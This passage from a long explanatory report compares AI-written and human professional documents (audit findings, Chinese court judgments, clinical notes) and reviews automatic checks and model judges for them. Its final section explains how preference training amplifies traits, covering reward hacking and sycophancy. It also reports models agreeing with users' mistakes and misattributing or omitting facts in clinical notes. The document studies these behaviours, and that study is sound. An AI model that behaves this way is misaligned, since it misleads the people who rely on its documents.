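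Showing the models examples helped little. The researchers added one, two or three human texts from the same register to the prompt, each on a different subject from the assigned one. The smaller Llama model improved sharply in fiction and news, where it had started far from the human texts. Otherwise the effect was minor, and in conversation that model did better with one example than with two or three. No model reached the human range. The researchers also reworded the conversation prompt four times, varying its order, tone and formality, which changed the models' distances from the human texts but not their ranking.

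In all five registers, every model used more participial clauses and nominalisations than people did, except the Qwen models in fiction. GPT-4o had also used more of both in the continuation experiment. The models varied less from text to text than the human writers in every register except conversation.

These seven models are small or medium-sized by current standards, and Nieth and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' ability to reason before answering. A larger model that plans its text first might do better.

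### Models released in 2026 and professional documents

No published study appears to have counted Biber's full set of features in writing by the leading models of 2026. The closest, *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026), tested nine models released that year, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. In casual chats, coding sessions and school essays, it counted a few features that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading.

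All nine models used more rare word combinations than people did, and more often gave an inanimate subject a verb that normally needs a living one. In an audit report, this would produce sentences like "the update swallowed the second approval". In conversation, most of the models also strung more nouns together, as in "payment approval software update". A council member could probably understand either phrase, but she wouldn't know from the first whom to ask about the missing check.

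The human comparison texts were not a close match. For chat, Clark and colleagues used film and television subtitles, which differ from the way most people talk to an assistant. They therefore added a second comparison, in which a program translated each sentence of the model's text into Japanese and back. This should change the wording but keep the meaning, so if a feature becomes rarer, the model had used it where a plainer alternative was available. Translation programs replace unusual phrasing with common phrasing in any text, which could explain part of the drop. It can't explain all of it, because rare word combinations fell little or not at all in text from an older Llama model and from the base version of Olmo, a model whose developers publish every stage of its training. Within the Olmo family, the drop was larger in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, and larger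 still in the version trained to reason.

Newer models are not always worse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, though the difference was clear-cut in only eight. The gaps were smaller in essays than in chat or coding, which is mildly encouraging for documents that a model writes in one go.

Professional documents have had less attention, largely because real ones are confidential. In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) had two small models write four kinds of mental health records and analysed the grammar of 192 of them. Clauses that describe actions made up 83% to 89% of the care plans, against 61% to 67% of the other three kinds. Verbs of speaking, as in "the patient reported", were common in letters to and from family doctors and rare in care plans. So even small models adjust their grammar to the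 kind of document. The researchers had no real records for comparison, so they could not say whether the models adjusted their grammar by the right amount. A clinician on the team also thought some of the wording unlikely in a genuine record.

When researchers have the original texts, they can compare human and machine writing directly. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) compared existing clinical notes with versions reworded by models. The new notes were shorter overall but had longer sentences, and they replaced some anatomical and specialist terms with more general ones. A doctor who writes "3 cm bruise L upper arm" would probably consider the longer sentences and more general terms worse.

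A third clinical project, *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), compared a model's answers to clinical questions with clinicians' answers on 45 features. Several suit medicine better than Biber's features do, such as the number of medical abbreviations and the frequency of the phrase "the patient". But the comparison covered only 20 cases. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of the 45 features would seem to differ by chance unless the analysis corrected for the number of tests.

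None of this work covers audit findings or court reports. An audit office could make this comparison itself with the method of Nieth and colleagues, but the human baseline requires two separate sets of texts, and the results became steady only at around 400 texts per set. The office would therefore need at least 800 findings of similar type, which is more than many offices have.

The office would also have to decide whether to test a model as a writer or as an editor. In nearly all of these experiments the model writes the text, but many auditors would write their own finding and ask a model to tidy it. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared the two uses on 14 simple measures of style. Text that models wrote from scratch had a markedly wider vocabulary than human text, and its words were more evenly spread. When models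 edited human text, the vocabulary widened only slightly and the words became less evenly spread. Editing most changed the proportion of content words, which had hardly mattered for the text written from scratch. The office therefore can't assume that a model that drafts badly will also edit badly, or the reverse.

### What matching frequencies cannot show

Even if a model fell within the human range on all 67 features, its documents could still be false. Changing the auditors' "14 of the 60" to "41 of the 60" would leave all of Biber's counts the same. Neither experiment required accuracy. Milička and colleagues told the tuned models that the text "does not need to be factually correct", and Nieth and colleagues used a news prompt that allowed the model to add names and other facts. Both choices make sense in a study of style, but they mean that a model could come first in either ranking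 with made-up stories. Nieth and colleagues warn that closeness to human writing doesn't guarantee fluency or correct facts.

A document can also have the right frequencies and still be unfit for its purpose. Biber counts verbs of speaking such as "say", "allege" and "confirm" as a single feature. Changing "Ms Reed alleged" to "Ms Reed confirmed" in a Victorian court report would barely alter the profile, even though "allegation" has a set meaning there. The counts also miss most genre conventions, because these concern parts that occur once. For example, deleting the criteria from a finding removes a sentence or two and barely affects the rates.

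Writing like an expert is weak evidence of expertise. Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models*, counted Biber's linguistic features in 1,619 data analysis reports by students from 2021 to 2025. After chat assistants became common, the students' style moved closer to that of four language models and to that of published statisticians. The change was greatest in the first and last fifths of the reports, roughly the introduction and conclusion. The researchers did not record which students had used a model, and some may simply have learned to write better. The counts look the same in either case, and a teacher still has to read the report to judge whether the student understood the regression.

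## Testing documents against a profession's own standards

Comparing feature rates takes hundreds of documents, but an audit manager usually has one draft and wants to know whether it meets her profession's standards. Researchers have tried to automate that judgment for court decisions and clinical notes, with mixed results, but have barely started on audit findings.

### Why general scores fail

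Most automatic scores compare a machine-written text with a reference text that a person wrote for the same task. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that the two texts share. BERTScore uses a language model to match words by meaning, so "car" gets credit for matching "automobile".

These scores mix content with style, and they can miss the wording that matters most. Suppose the reference for a court report reads "Ms Reed told me that Sam had fallen from a swing". One draft reads "Ms Reed confirmed that Sam had fallen from a swing", and another reads "According to Ms Reed, Sam fell off a swing". A simple overlap score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The first draft shares nine words with the reference and scores 18/21, or 0.86, even though it turns a mother's account into a confirmed fact. The second keeps it as her account but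 shares only five words and scores 10/20, or 0.50.

Checking drafts against written rules would miss much of a profession's style, because much of it is tacit. A lawyer may strike out a phrase at once without being able to say what rule it broke. Many evaluators therefore use a model judge, a second language model prompted to grade drafts. If the prompt only asks for a mark out of ten for legal style, the judge has to supply the standard itself.

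### A style score for Chinese judgments

Ma, Ye and Xie (2026), in *CLASE*, derive the standard from real documents. Their score covers the style of Chinese civil judgments, specifically the section in which the court analyses the dispute and gives its reasons. It takes four steps to build:

1. A small model rewrites a passage from a real judgment in everyday Chinese, with instructions to keep the meaning, the names and the sequence of topics.
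2. A larger model turns the everyday version back into legal language.
3. A still larger model compares the restored passage with the original and lists the stylistic problems. For each problem it saves a pair of excerpts, one with the court's wording and one with the model's.
4. After 4,000 judgments, a program measures 100 linguistic features of every saved excerpt, including the complexity of its characters and its mix of parts of speech. Logistic regression, a statistical method, then gives each feature a weight so that the weighted sum separates the courts' excerpts from the models' as well as possible.

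The detour through everyday language gives the program two passages with roughly the same content, so most of what separates them should be style.

To score a new text, the program adds up the weighted values of the 25 features with the largest weights. It converts the sum z to a score from 0 to 10 with the formula 10 / (1 + e^(−z)), so a sum of 0 gives 5 and a sum of 2 gives 8.8.

A model judge gives another score out of 10, based on seven aspects of the text. Nouns and verbs count for 30% each, adjectives for 20%, and function words, coherence, sentence structure and customary word combinations for 5% each. For each aspect, the judge first writes ten queries about possible problems. The program looks up the ten most similar faulty excerpts for each query, along with the courts' wording of the same points, and the judge grades the text using these examples.

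The final score comes from the average, a, of the two:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(a/10 − 0.5)))

A text with 6 for its features and 8 from the judge has an average of 7 and a final score of 0.88.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on 200 other judgments. They again had a model make the passages colloquial, but this time GPT-4o restored them, following instructions that simulated different skill levels and priorities, such as efficiency or formality. Two legal experts compared each restored text with the original and graded the same seven aspects. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

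| Method | Correlation with the experts |
|---|---|
| CLASE, both scores combined | 0.83 |
| CLASE, features alone | 0.79 |
| ROUGE | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge, shown the original | 0.32 |
| CLASE, judge alone | 0.32 |
| BERTScore | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge, unaided | 0.07 |

The features alone account for about 63% of the variation in the experts' grades (0.79 squared), and adding the judge raises that to about 68%. The unaided GPT-4o-mini judge was almost useless, partly because it gave nearly every text the same grade. Its grades had a standard deviation of 0.47, against 1.72 for the experts. ROUGE did better than any judge, but it had the advantage of comparing each text with the judgment from which the text had been made, a reference that nobody has for a new case.

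A correlation of 0.83 is impressive, but the test conditions were favorable. The researchers made the test texts with the same degrade-and-restore procedure as the training texts, and the faults it produces may differ from those in a judgment a model drafts from a case file. They also had GPT-4o simulate different levels of skill, which widened the range of quality in the test texts and made a high correlation easier to reach. However, GPT-4o had no part in the training data, so the score does not just detect one model's habits.

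Two experts are too few to represent a profession, and these two graded the same aspects with the same weights as the judge. The results also cover only one section of one kind of document. Ma and colleagues did not check the rewritten passages by hand on a large scale, so some of the "style" differences may be facts lost in rewriting the passages into everyday Chinese and back. The released code is a better starting point for copying the method than the published figures, which do not quite fit the formula. They include a standard deviation of 2.0 for the combined score, which is impossible for a score between 0 and 1.

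The method's findings may be more useful than the score. The models' legal prose was sometimes too plain, with colloquial words or the wrong technical term, and sometimes falsely ornate, with wordy or archaic constructions that only sounded legal. In a report on Sam, the plain fault might be "Sam's mum reckons he came off the swing", and the ornate one "it is averred that the said infant was precipitated from a swing".

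Overly ornate writing is more dangerous than overly plain writing because, according to Ma and colleagues, it often introduces legal concepts that do not exist. Asking a model to be more formal to fix plain writing can cause this problem.

The researchers also observed complaints from legal professionals in Chinese courts. One was that models used the same verb for relying on a statute and relying on evidence, where courts use different ones. Another was that models confused forms of "to be" that carry different degrees of certainty. In a published example, the CLASE judge identified both faults without being told about either convention. So a model judge with good examples may still be useful for its comments, even if its grades add little.

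### Clinical notes in blind ratings and in use

Human raters can also disagree about a machine-written document because they know different things about the events it describes. Two evaluations from KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario, illustrate this. Occupational therapists there write scratch notes around a session and later turn them into SOAP notes. In a pilot, ten therapists used Microsoft's Copilot for this conversion for three weeks, then spent three weeks using KAUWbot, a small Llama 3 model trained on the centre's past notes.

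Amenyo, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of AI-Generated Pediatric Rehabilitation SOAP-Note Quality*, collected 432 notes, 108 of each of four kinds. Four experienced clinicians, who did not know where the notes came from, rated every note from one to three on clarity, completeness, concision, relevance and organisation.

| Kind of note | Average out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Written by a therapist | 11.5 |
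| KAUWbot, unedited | 12.7 |
| Copilot, edited by a therapist | 12.8 |
| KAUWbot, edited by a therapist | 13.1 |

Amenyo and colleagues report no significant difference between the four kinds of note (p = 0.45). But their test compared only 16 numbers, the average score each clinician gave each kind, and it treated differences in strictness between clinicians as noise. Those differences were large, with one clinician giving the therapists' own notes an average of 8.2 and another 12.9. All four clinicians still ranked the therapists' notes last. If the four kinds were equally good and the clinicians ranked them independently, all four would agree on the worst kind only about once in 64 times, so the raters probably did prefer the machine-assisted notes.

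The researchers adapted their criteria from a longer instrument but left out its item on correctness. A sample Copilot note in their paper shows why correctness matters. Under "objective", the note lists a caregiver's report that the child drinks from a cup at home. The next line, also under "objective", records that the child has practised this once or twice, without attributing this to the caregiver. The note is clear, concise and well organised, but it puts the caregiver's reports with the therapist's own observations.

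The therapists who used the tools noticed such errors because they had been at the sessions. Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025), in *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, interviewed 20 of the centre's clinicians, including the ten in the pilot, whom they interviewed before and after it. One therapist found the subjective section empty and the family's updates in the plan. Another wrote that a child was anxious and got back a note that the child "has anxiety", which reads as a diagnosis she was not allowed to make. A third found that material from other people's reports was presented as her own observations, and that both models had dropped her recommendations.

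Some therapists started writing their scratch notes almost as finished SOAP notes so that the model would make fewer mistakes, which removed most of the point of using it. One skipped the tool for half to three quarters of her notes. The interviews show that a stranger can rate a note highly even though its author still needs to rewrite it. They can't show how common each error was, because nobody counted the errors.

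An outside expert can catch faults of register more easily than faults of fact. Sharoff and colleagues generated mental health records for 12,960 invented patients, covering every combination of details such as age, ethnicity, diagnosis and medication. Using two models and four kinds of record, they produced more than 100,000 texts. The team's clinician, a professor of mental health nursing, reviewed the 192 texts whose grammar the team had analysed.

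He found that the structure and terminology were mostly right, but that some passages belonged in other kinds of documents. Referral letters to mental health specialists explained what an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, is for, which belongs in a textbook. A care plan opened with "I, the psychiatrist, have been assigned", as if it were evidence for a court. The team thinks the models had probably never seen real patient records and had borrowed from textbooks, research papers and court submissions instead. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the models they were psychiatrists who had to write a report.

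Other passages sounded clinical but were too vague to use. One record listed a patient's treatment as "lithium and antipsychotics" without naming the antipsychotic. Another based a diagnosis on "a comprehensive evaluation" with laboratory tests but included no test names or results.

The most serious fault could be found only by comparing records, since each one might have passed a review of its style. The Llama model mentioned marijuana 25 times in records of White British patients and 1,189 times in records of Afro-Caribbean patients whose other details were the same. There were twice as many Afro-Caribbean patients, so the rate per patient was about 24 times as high.

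### Why model judges miss omissions

Omissions are the most common error in AI-written clinical notes, making up 54% to 86% of all errors in three audits that Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. A rater who sees only the note has little chance of finding them. Fox and colleagues tested whether a model judge that also has the consultation transcript can do better. Their lead author works at Composo, and they use one of the tested judges in their own evaluations.

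The researchers first needed notes with known errors. Clinicians' notes were too unreliable to use as a reference. The researchers checked 98 of them, from two public collections, against the transcripts, and every one had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. They therefore listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note to match the list, and made a copy with a single error. This gave 500 pairs of notes. The flawed copy omitted a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202.

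The team built eight judges by combining three two-way choices. Some judges checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether the note left out anything important. Each judge either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and the team asked it either once or eight times. They calculated how often each judge rated the flawed copy lower than the clean one, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 0.50.

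The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The best judge's lowest score, 0.53, was for facts that were missing from one section but appeared elsewhere in the note. Such an omission still matters to a doctor who looks for an allergy under "allergies" and doesn't read the rest.

In practice a judge gets one note, with no clean copy for comparison. The judge that caught the most omissions flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 32% of the complete notes. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, which is barely better than flagging notes at random.

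The researchers' explanation is that the judge can check a false statement in the note against the transcript, but an omission leaves no statement to check. Rewording the prompt and asking several times made little difference. Listing the facts first and then checking whether each was in the note did help, which replaces one open question with many yes-or-no questions.

The study tested two ways of finding omissions in the notes. In the first, one model lists the facts from the transcript without seeing the note, another removes weak entries and grades the rest by severity, and the judge then looks for each fact in the note. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. In the second, a single long prompt tells one model to follow the same procedure. This caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. If 30 notes in a batch of 100 had an omission,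 the single prompt would catch about 11 of them, miss 19 and wrongly flag about four complete notes.

These numbers depend on the judge. The eight basic judges all used one GPT-family model, which had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers chose this setting to match the cost limits of real deployments. The long prompt worked only when the model was allowed to reason. A Gemini model, which could not run without some reasoning, was also weak at detecting omissions, but one version of it flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and under 4% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues also set the flagging rules for their two better methods after seeing results, so the rates may make those methods look somewhat better than they are. They had to set the thresholds again for notes from commercial products.

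Human review is also an unreliable fallback. In an earlier experiment on AI-drafted messages to patients, which Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as other mistakes.

### Checks for audit findings

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of machine-written audit findings that checks for criteria, condition, cause and effect. The closest is in *AuditWen*, for which Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a small Chinese model on audit tasks, including writing audit documents. Their test set had only six such documents. AuditWen scored 0.684 on BERTScore and GPT-4 scored 0.670, but GPT-4 scored higher on another automatic metric.

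The researchers add that models without audit training failed to follow the required format. In their published example, the prompt asked for a template in which an official under audit accounts for their time in office, but GPT-4 wrote one for the head of the audit team. A BERTScore difference of 0.014 does not reveal this kind of error.

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tests the work behind a finding. The researchers gave 11 leading models the records of six invented companies and asked them to complete 45 workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their tests and conclusions. Licensed auditors prepared or reviewed the reference answers, and a workpaper passed only if it met all of about ten checks. The best model passed 69% of the time on a single attempt, but it passed all eight attempts on only 20 of the 45 tasks. Strict marking partly explains these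 results, because a model that met each of ten independent checks 96% of the time would pass only about two workpapers in three. The researchers also warn that a workpaper can pass and still contain errors or omissions that the checks don't cover.

An audit office could write a similar set of checks for findings. Each element would need two checks, one for whether the draft includes it and one for whether the evidence supports it.

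| Element | Is it in the draft? | Is it grounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The draft names a rule and where it comes from. | The rule exists, applied at the time and requires what the draft states. |
| Condition | The draft gives the number of exceptions, the number tested, the period and how the auditors chose the sample. | Every figure matches the workpapers. |
| Cause | The draft explains why the condition differs from the criteria, or states that the auditors could not establish why. | Records support the explanation, or the draft names the person who gave it. |
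| Effect | The draft gives an actual or possible consequence. | Amounts match the workpapers, and a possible consequence has not become a certain one. |

The chat version of the finding about the city's payments would fail the first check for criteria and the second for cause.

The second column of checks matters most when users give a tool little information. Users of AuditPal AI, a commercial tool that drafts audit findings, enter the condition and can leave out the criteria and the cause. If they leave out the criteria and the draft includes a rule, the model has supplied it, and an auditor has to check whether it is real.

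A program can compare the figures and a model judge can look for a named rule, but an auditor still has to decide whether the cause is convincing. The checklist can't require all four elements every time, because some findings don't need them all. It also needs to fit the type of finding. Graduate School USA's training text *Audit Findings* separates traditional findings, which compare performance with criteria, from impact findings, which assess what results a programme caused. The two types have different elements, so a checklist for one would fail good examples of the other.

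The four elements do not cover everything a council member needs. The auditors could not obtain records of the software update, and they had not verified the $12,900 that the Director said the City had recovered. A draft could leave out both facts and still pass all eight checks. Listing the important facts from the workpapers before anyone reads the draft, then looking for each one in it, worked for clinical notes and would help here.

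The office should test its checklist before relying on it, and the simplest way is to damage good findings on purpose. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* is an example from computer security. Its researchers took *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026)

 as their title, and their method was to strip the assumptions, baselines and criteria out of security analysts' reports and see whether a model's comments mentioned the gap. An audit office could delete the reference to the purchasing policy from the finding on payments and see whether the checker objects.

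It is hard to delete a fact from a document cleanly. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. In the finding on payments, deleting the paragraph on criteria would still leave a hint of the rule in the heading.

To test a checker, an audit office should introduce flaws into the evidence as well as the text. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a model write 600 audit reports on 60 AI policy cases with ten different sets of evidence. One set had the right format but did not belong to the case, and reports that cited it could still sound plausible. The office could likewise attach workpapers from a different audit to a sound finding, and a good checker should reject the pair.

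The test must include some undamaged findings, because a checker that rejects everything will catch every fault. One of the fact-checking methods that Fox and colleagues tried flagged 98.7% of complete notes. The test also needs enough findings to estimate the detection rate precisely. If a checker catches 80 of 100 damaged findings, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. Because deliberate damage is more clear-cut than the mistakes models make, the office should also include machine-written drafts that its reviewers have sent back.

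## How training on human preferences shifts a model's register

Tuned models write less like people than their base models do, and preference training is the most commonly suspected cause. The people who compare chat answers may only slightly prefer warmth, length or bullet points. A short calculation shows how training can turn that slight preference into a habit, and how the habit can carry over to documents those people never saw.

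### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose raters compare pairs of chat answers that differ only in whether they end with a reassuring sentence, and they pick the reassuring answer 60% of the time. Developers usually fit a reward model to such choices with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a score, r, and makes the rater's choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

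P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The odds of choosing A are then e^(r_A − r_B). Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, so a reward model that fits these raters exactly will score the reassuring answer ln 1.5, or about 0.405, higher than the plain one.

The developer next trains the chat model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for leaving the starting model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which for a request x is to maximise

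E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y|x) is the new model's probability of giving response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the new model's responses. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior becomes more different. β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

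To find the best π, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. Each unit of probability on y brings in r(x, y) and costs β(ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + 1). At the optimum no such move can help, so r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

If two responses differ only in the reassuring sentence, everything else cancels, so training multiplies the odds of reassurance by exp(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β).

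Suppose the starting model ends 2% of its court reports with reassurance, which is odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 57.7, so the odds rise to 1.18 and the share rises to 1.18/2.18, or 54%. At β = 1, the multiplier is only 1.5, and the share rises to about 3%.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of court reports with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4% |
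| 0.2 | 7.6 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 54% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99% |

*Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) describes a β of 0.1 as the standard default for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that aims at the same optimum without a reward model. But β means little on its own, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so readers can't use this table to work out how far a commercial model has drifted.

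### What the calculation takes for granted

Nobody in this example compared two court reports. The 54% share depends on the reward model raising the score for reassurance as much in a court report as in a chat. If reassurance didn't raise the score of a court report, the share would stay at 2%.

The calculation also assumes that reports with and without the trait are equally good in every other way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a condition that holds without this assumption. A trait becomes more common if the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the starting model's responses that have it than among those that don't. Comparing average rewards gives the right answer only when training changes the model very little.

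Training can spread a trait that raters usually like mildly but occasionally hate, even when they firmly reject the worst cases. Suppose raters compare ten equally likely reassuring answers with the same plain one. They prefer nine of the ten 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which makes light of a serious injury, only 1% of the time. The reassuring answers then have a slightly lower average reward than the plain answer. At β = 0.1, training still raises the odds of reassurance about 52-fold, because it nearly eliminates the tenth answer and makes the other nine much more likely.

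Real training may stop well short of the optimum. Shapira and colleagues note that their analysis, like the calculation above, assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, whereas in practice both the data for reward models and the training budget are limited. Developers also have reason to stop early, because optimising too hard for reward makes answers worse. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which DPO started to make answers worse before it had finished one pass through the data.

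In this formula, a trait that the starting model never produces can't grow, since any multiple of zero is zero. If the same preference is applied to a rare trait and a common one, the rare trait will still be less frequent after training. At β = 0.1, a preference that raises a trait from 2% to 54% would raise it from 0.2% to only 10%.

Real training can change a model's register more than the formula predicts, because the formula treats each request separately, while a single network answers all of them. A reward for one kind of request can therefore change the answers to another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case. OpenAI had trained its models to support an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, and the reward for that personality favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it scored outputs with those words above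 outputs without them on the same problems.

The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures also rose without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. The company also found many examples containing the words in the data for a later round of supervised training, which would have reinforced the habit. A slightly too reassuring tone could spread from chat to court reports in the same way, but it would be harder to spot than a stray "goblin", and far fewer people would flag it.

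### What reward models favour

The calculation used an invented preference. To measure real preferences, researchers need pairs of texts that differ in only one trait, because in ordinary data longer answers are often also better.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five traits: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each trait, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the trait, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that both texts carried whatever marks rewriting leaves. Three people judged each pair. Four reward models scored the same pairs, and three commercial models also judged them.

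The reward models chose the answer with the exaggerated trait more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. Both traits would harm an institutional document. Jargon resembles the falsely ornate legal prose that Ma and colleagues found in Chinese judgments, and a vague document would say "a significant number" instead of "14 of the 60 payments".

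The models picked the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, and the reward models agreed with people more about lists than about any other trait. So a reward model can match its raters' preferences and still be a poor guide to writing a court judgment, which has to connect one reason to the next. Making reward models match people more closely won't fix this if those people were judging chat answers.

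Some of the bias was already in the training data. In 2,500 of the human comparisons used to train these reward models, people picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. If they picked the answers with lists only because of the lists, then by the formula above, the share of documents with lists would rise from 2% to 93% at β = 0.1. The lists probably don't explain the whole preference, since those answers may have been better in other ways.

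The reward models exaggerated what they had learned. On the controlled pairs, where nothing else differed, the traits had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's, so the reward models favoured traits that people mildly disliked.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra comparisons. They took pairs in which neither answer had the trait, added it to the answer that people had rejected, and kept the label. The retrained models disagreed with people on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%, and did about as well as before on a general test of reward models. The average hides large differences between traits:

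| Trait | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List structure | +4.7 |

The two increases are overcorrections. The reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, and the new examples taught them to penalise both. The method works when a reward model overvalues a trait, so a developer has to measure the bias before trying to remove it. The tests were also narrow, using single English questions and artificial rewrites.

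Developers have known about some of these biases for years, but newer reward models still have them in altered forms. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including some of the highest-ranked public ones. An older model favoured long answers. Developers of several newer models had tried to remove that preference, but those models penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

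The reward models' bias against hedging is more worrying for institutional documents. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The test used quiz and mathematics questions, so the result may not carry over directly to reports. But auditors have to write sentences such as "We could not obtain records of the update", and training on such a reward would push a model to leave them out.

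The team also tried a simple repair. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. This reduced the biases about length, hedging and the order of answer options with little loss of overall accuracy. It failed for sycophancy, because the reward model stopped favouring agreement with users who were right as well as with those who were wrong.

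None of this shows whether a reward model takes account of context, and the 54% figure depends on whether it does. The best evidence comes from a single Mandarin construction, "not X, but Y", which is useful when someone might believe X. In an audit finding, "the cause was not carelessness, but a software update" makes sense if the department has blamed its staff, but if nobody has, the sentence introduces an accusation in order to deny it.

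Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, found that five commercial models used the "not X, but Y" construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people. Another language model classified 307 of these models' uses by whether the context called for a correction, and the researchers checked its labels. It classified 1.3% of the uses as wrong and 52.8% as unnecessary. In a small sample of human uses, a third were unnecessary.

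They then asked two leading models to compare each original answer with a version that kept only Y. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the original 0.63 when nothing in the context had raised X, while GPT-6.1-sol was nearly neutral at 0.52. Both judges favored the original wording about equally whether or not the context called for the correction, with differences of at most 0.005. That supports the assumption behind the 54%, though the answers were to general Chinese prompts and were not institutional documents.

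The theory also predicts which way a model will drift, and Shapira and colleagues tested that prediction on sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. For 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. They then had an instruction-tuned model produce several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had the higher average reward and less common on the others.

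The test confirms the direction of drift but not its size. Reward models favoured correcting the user on most questions, so preference training need not make a model more sycophantic overall. In this case, however, the model agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before. In a drafting tool, the same tendency could lead the model to state an auditor's passing remark that the Finance Department is careless as the cause of a finding.

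### Overused words

If preference training spreads people's slight preferences throughout a model's writing, it should change how often the model uses certain words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for words that a tuned model uses far more than its base model, then tested whether people prefer texts that contain them.

In one study, the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model were each given the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to continue. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base version, and "underscore" 124.9 times, against 4.3. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and all but one of these were also more common in its continuations than in the abstracts' real second halves.

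For the experiment, the tuned model wrote hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts from a list of keywords. The researchers scored each version by how many of the overused words it contained, giving more weight to words that tuning had boosted more. They excluded versions with words such as "realm" that participants might recognise as a sign of AI, and chose 30 pairs of versions with similar lengths but very different scores. The participants were 400 people from the Global South, where AI companies often recruit their raters. After the researchers removed careless participants, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the overused words.

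Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, even though each person made up to 20 of them. They also report a regression that accounts for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 55% and includes an even split. The regression result looks decisive in the paper because they test the 52.4% against zero instead of 50%.

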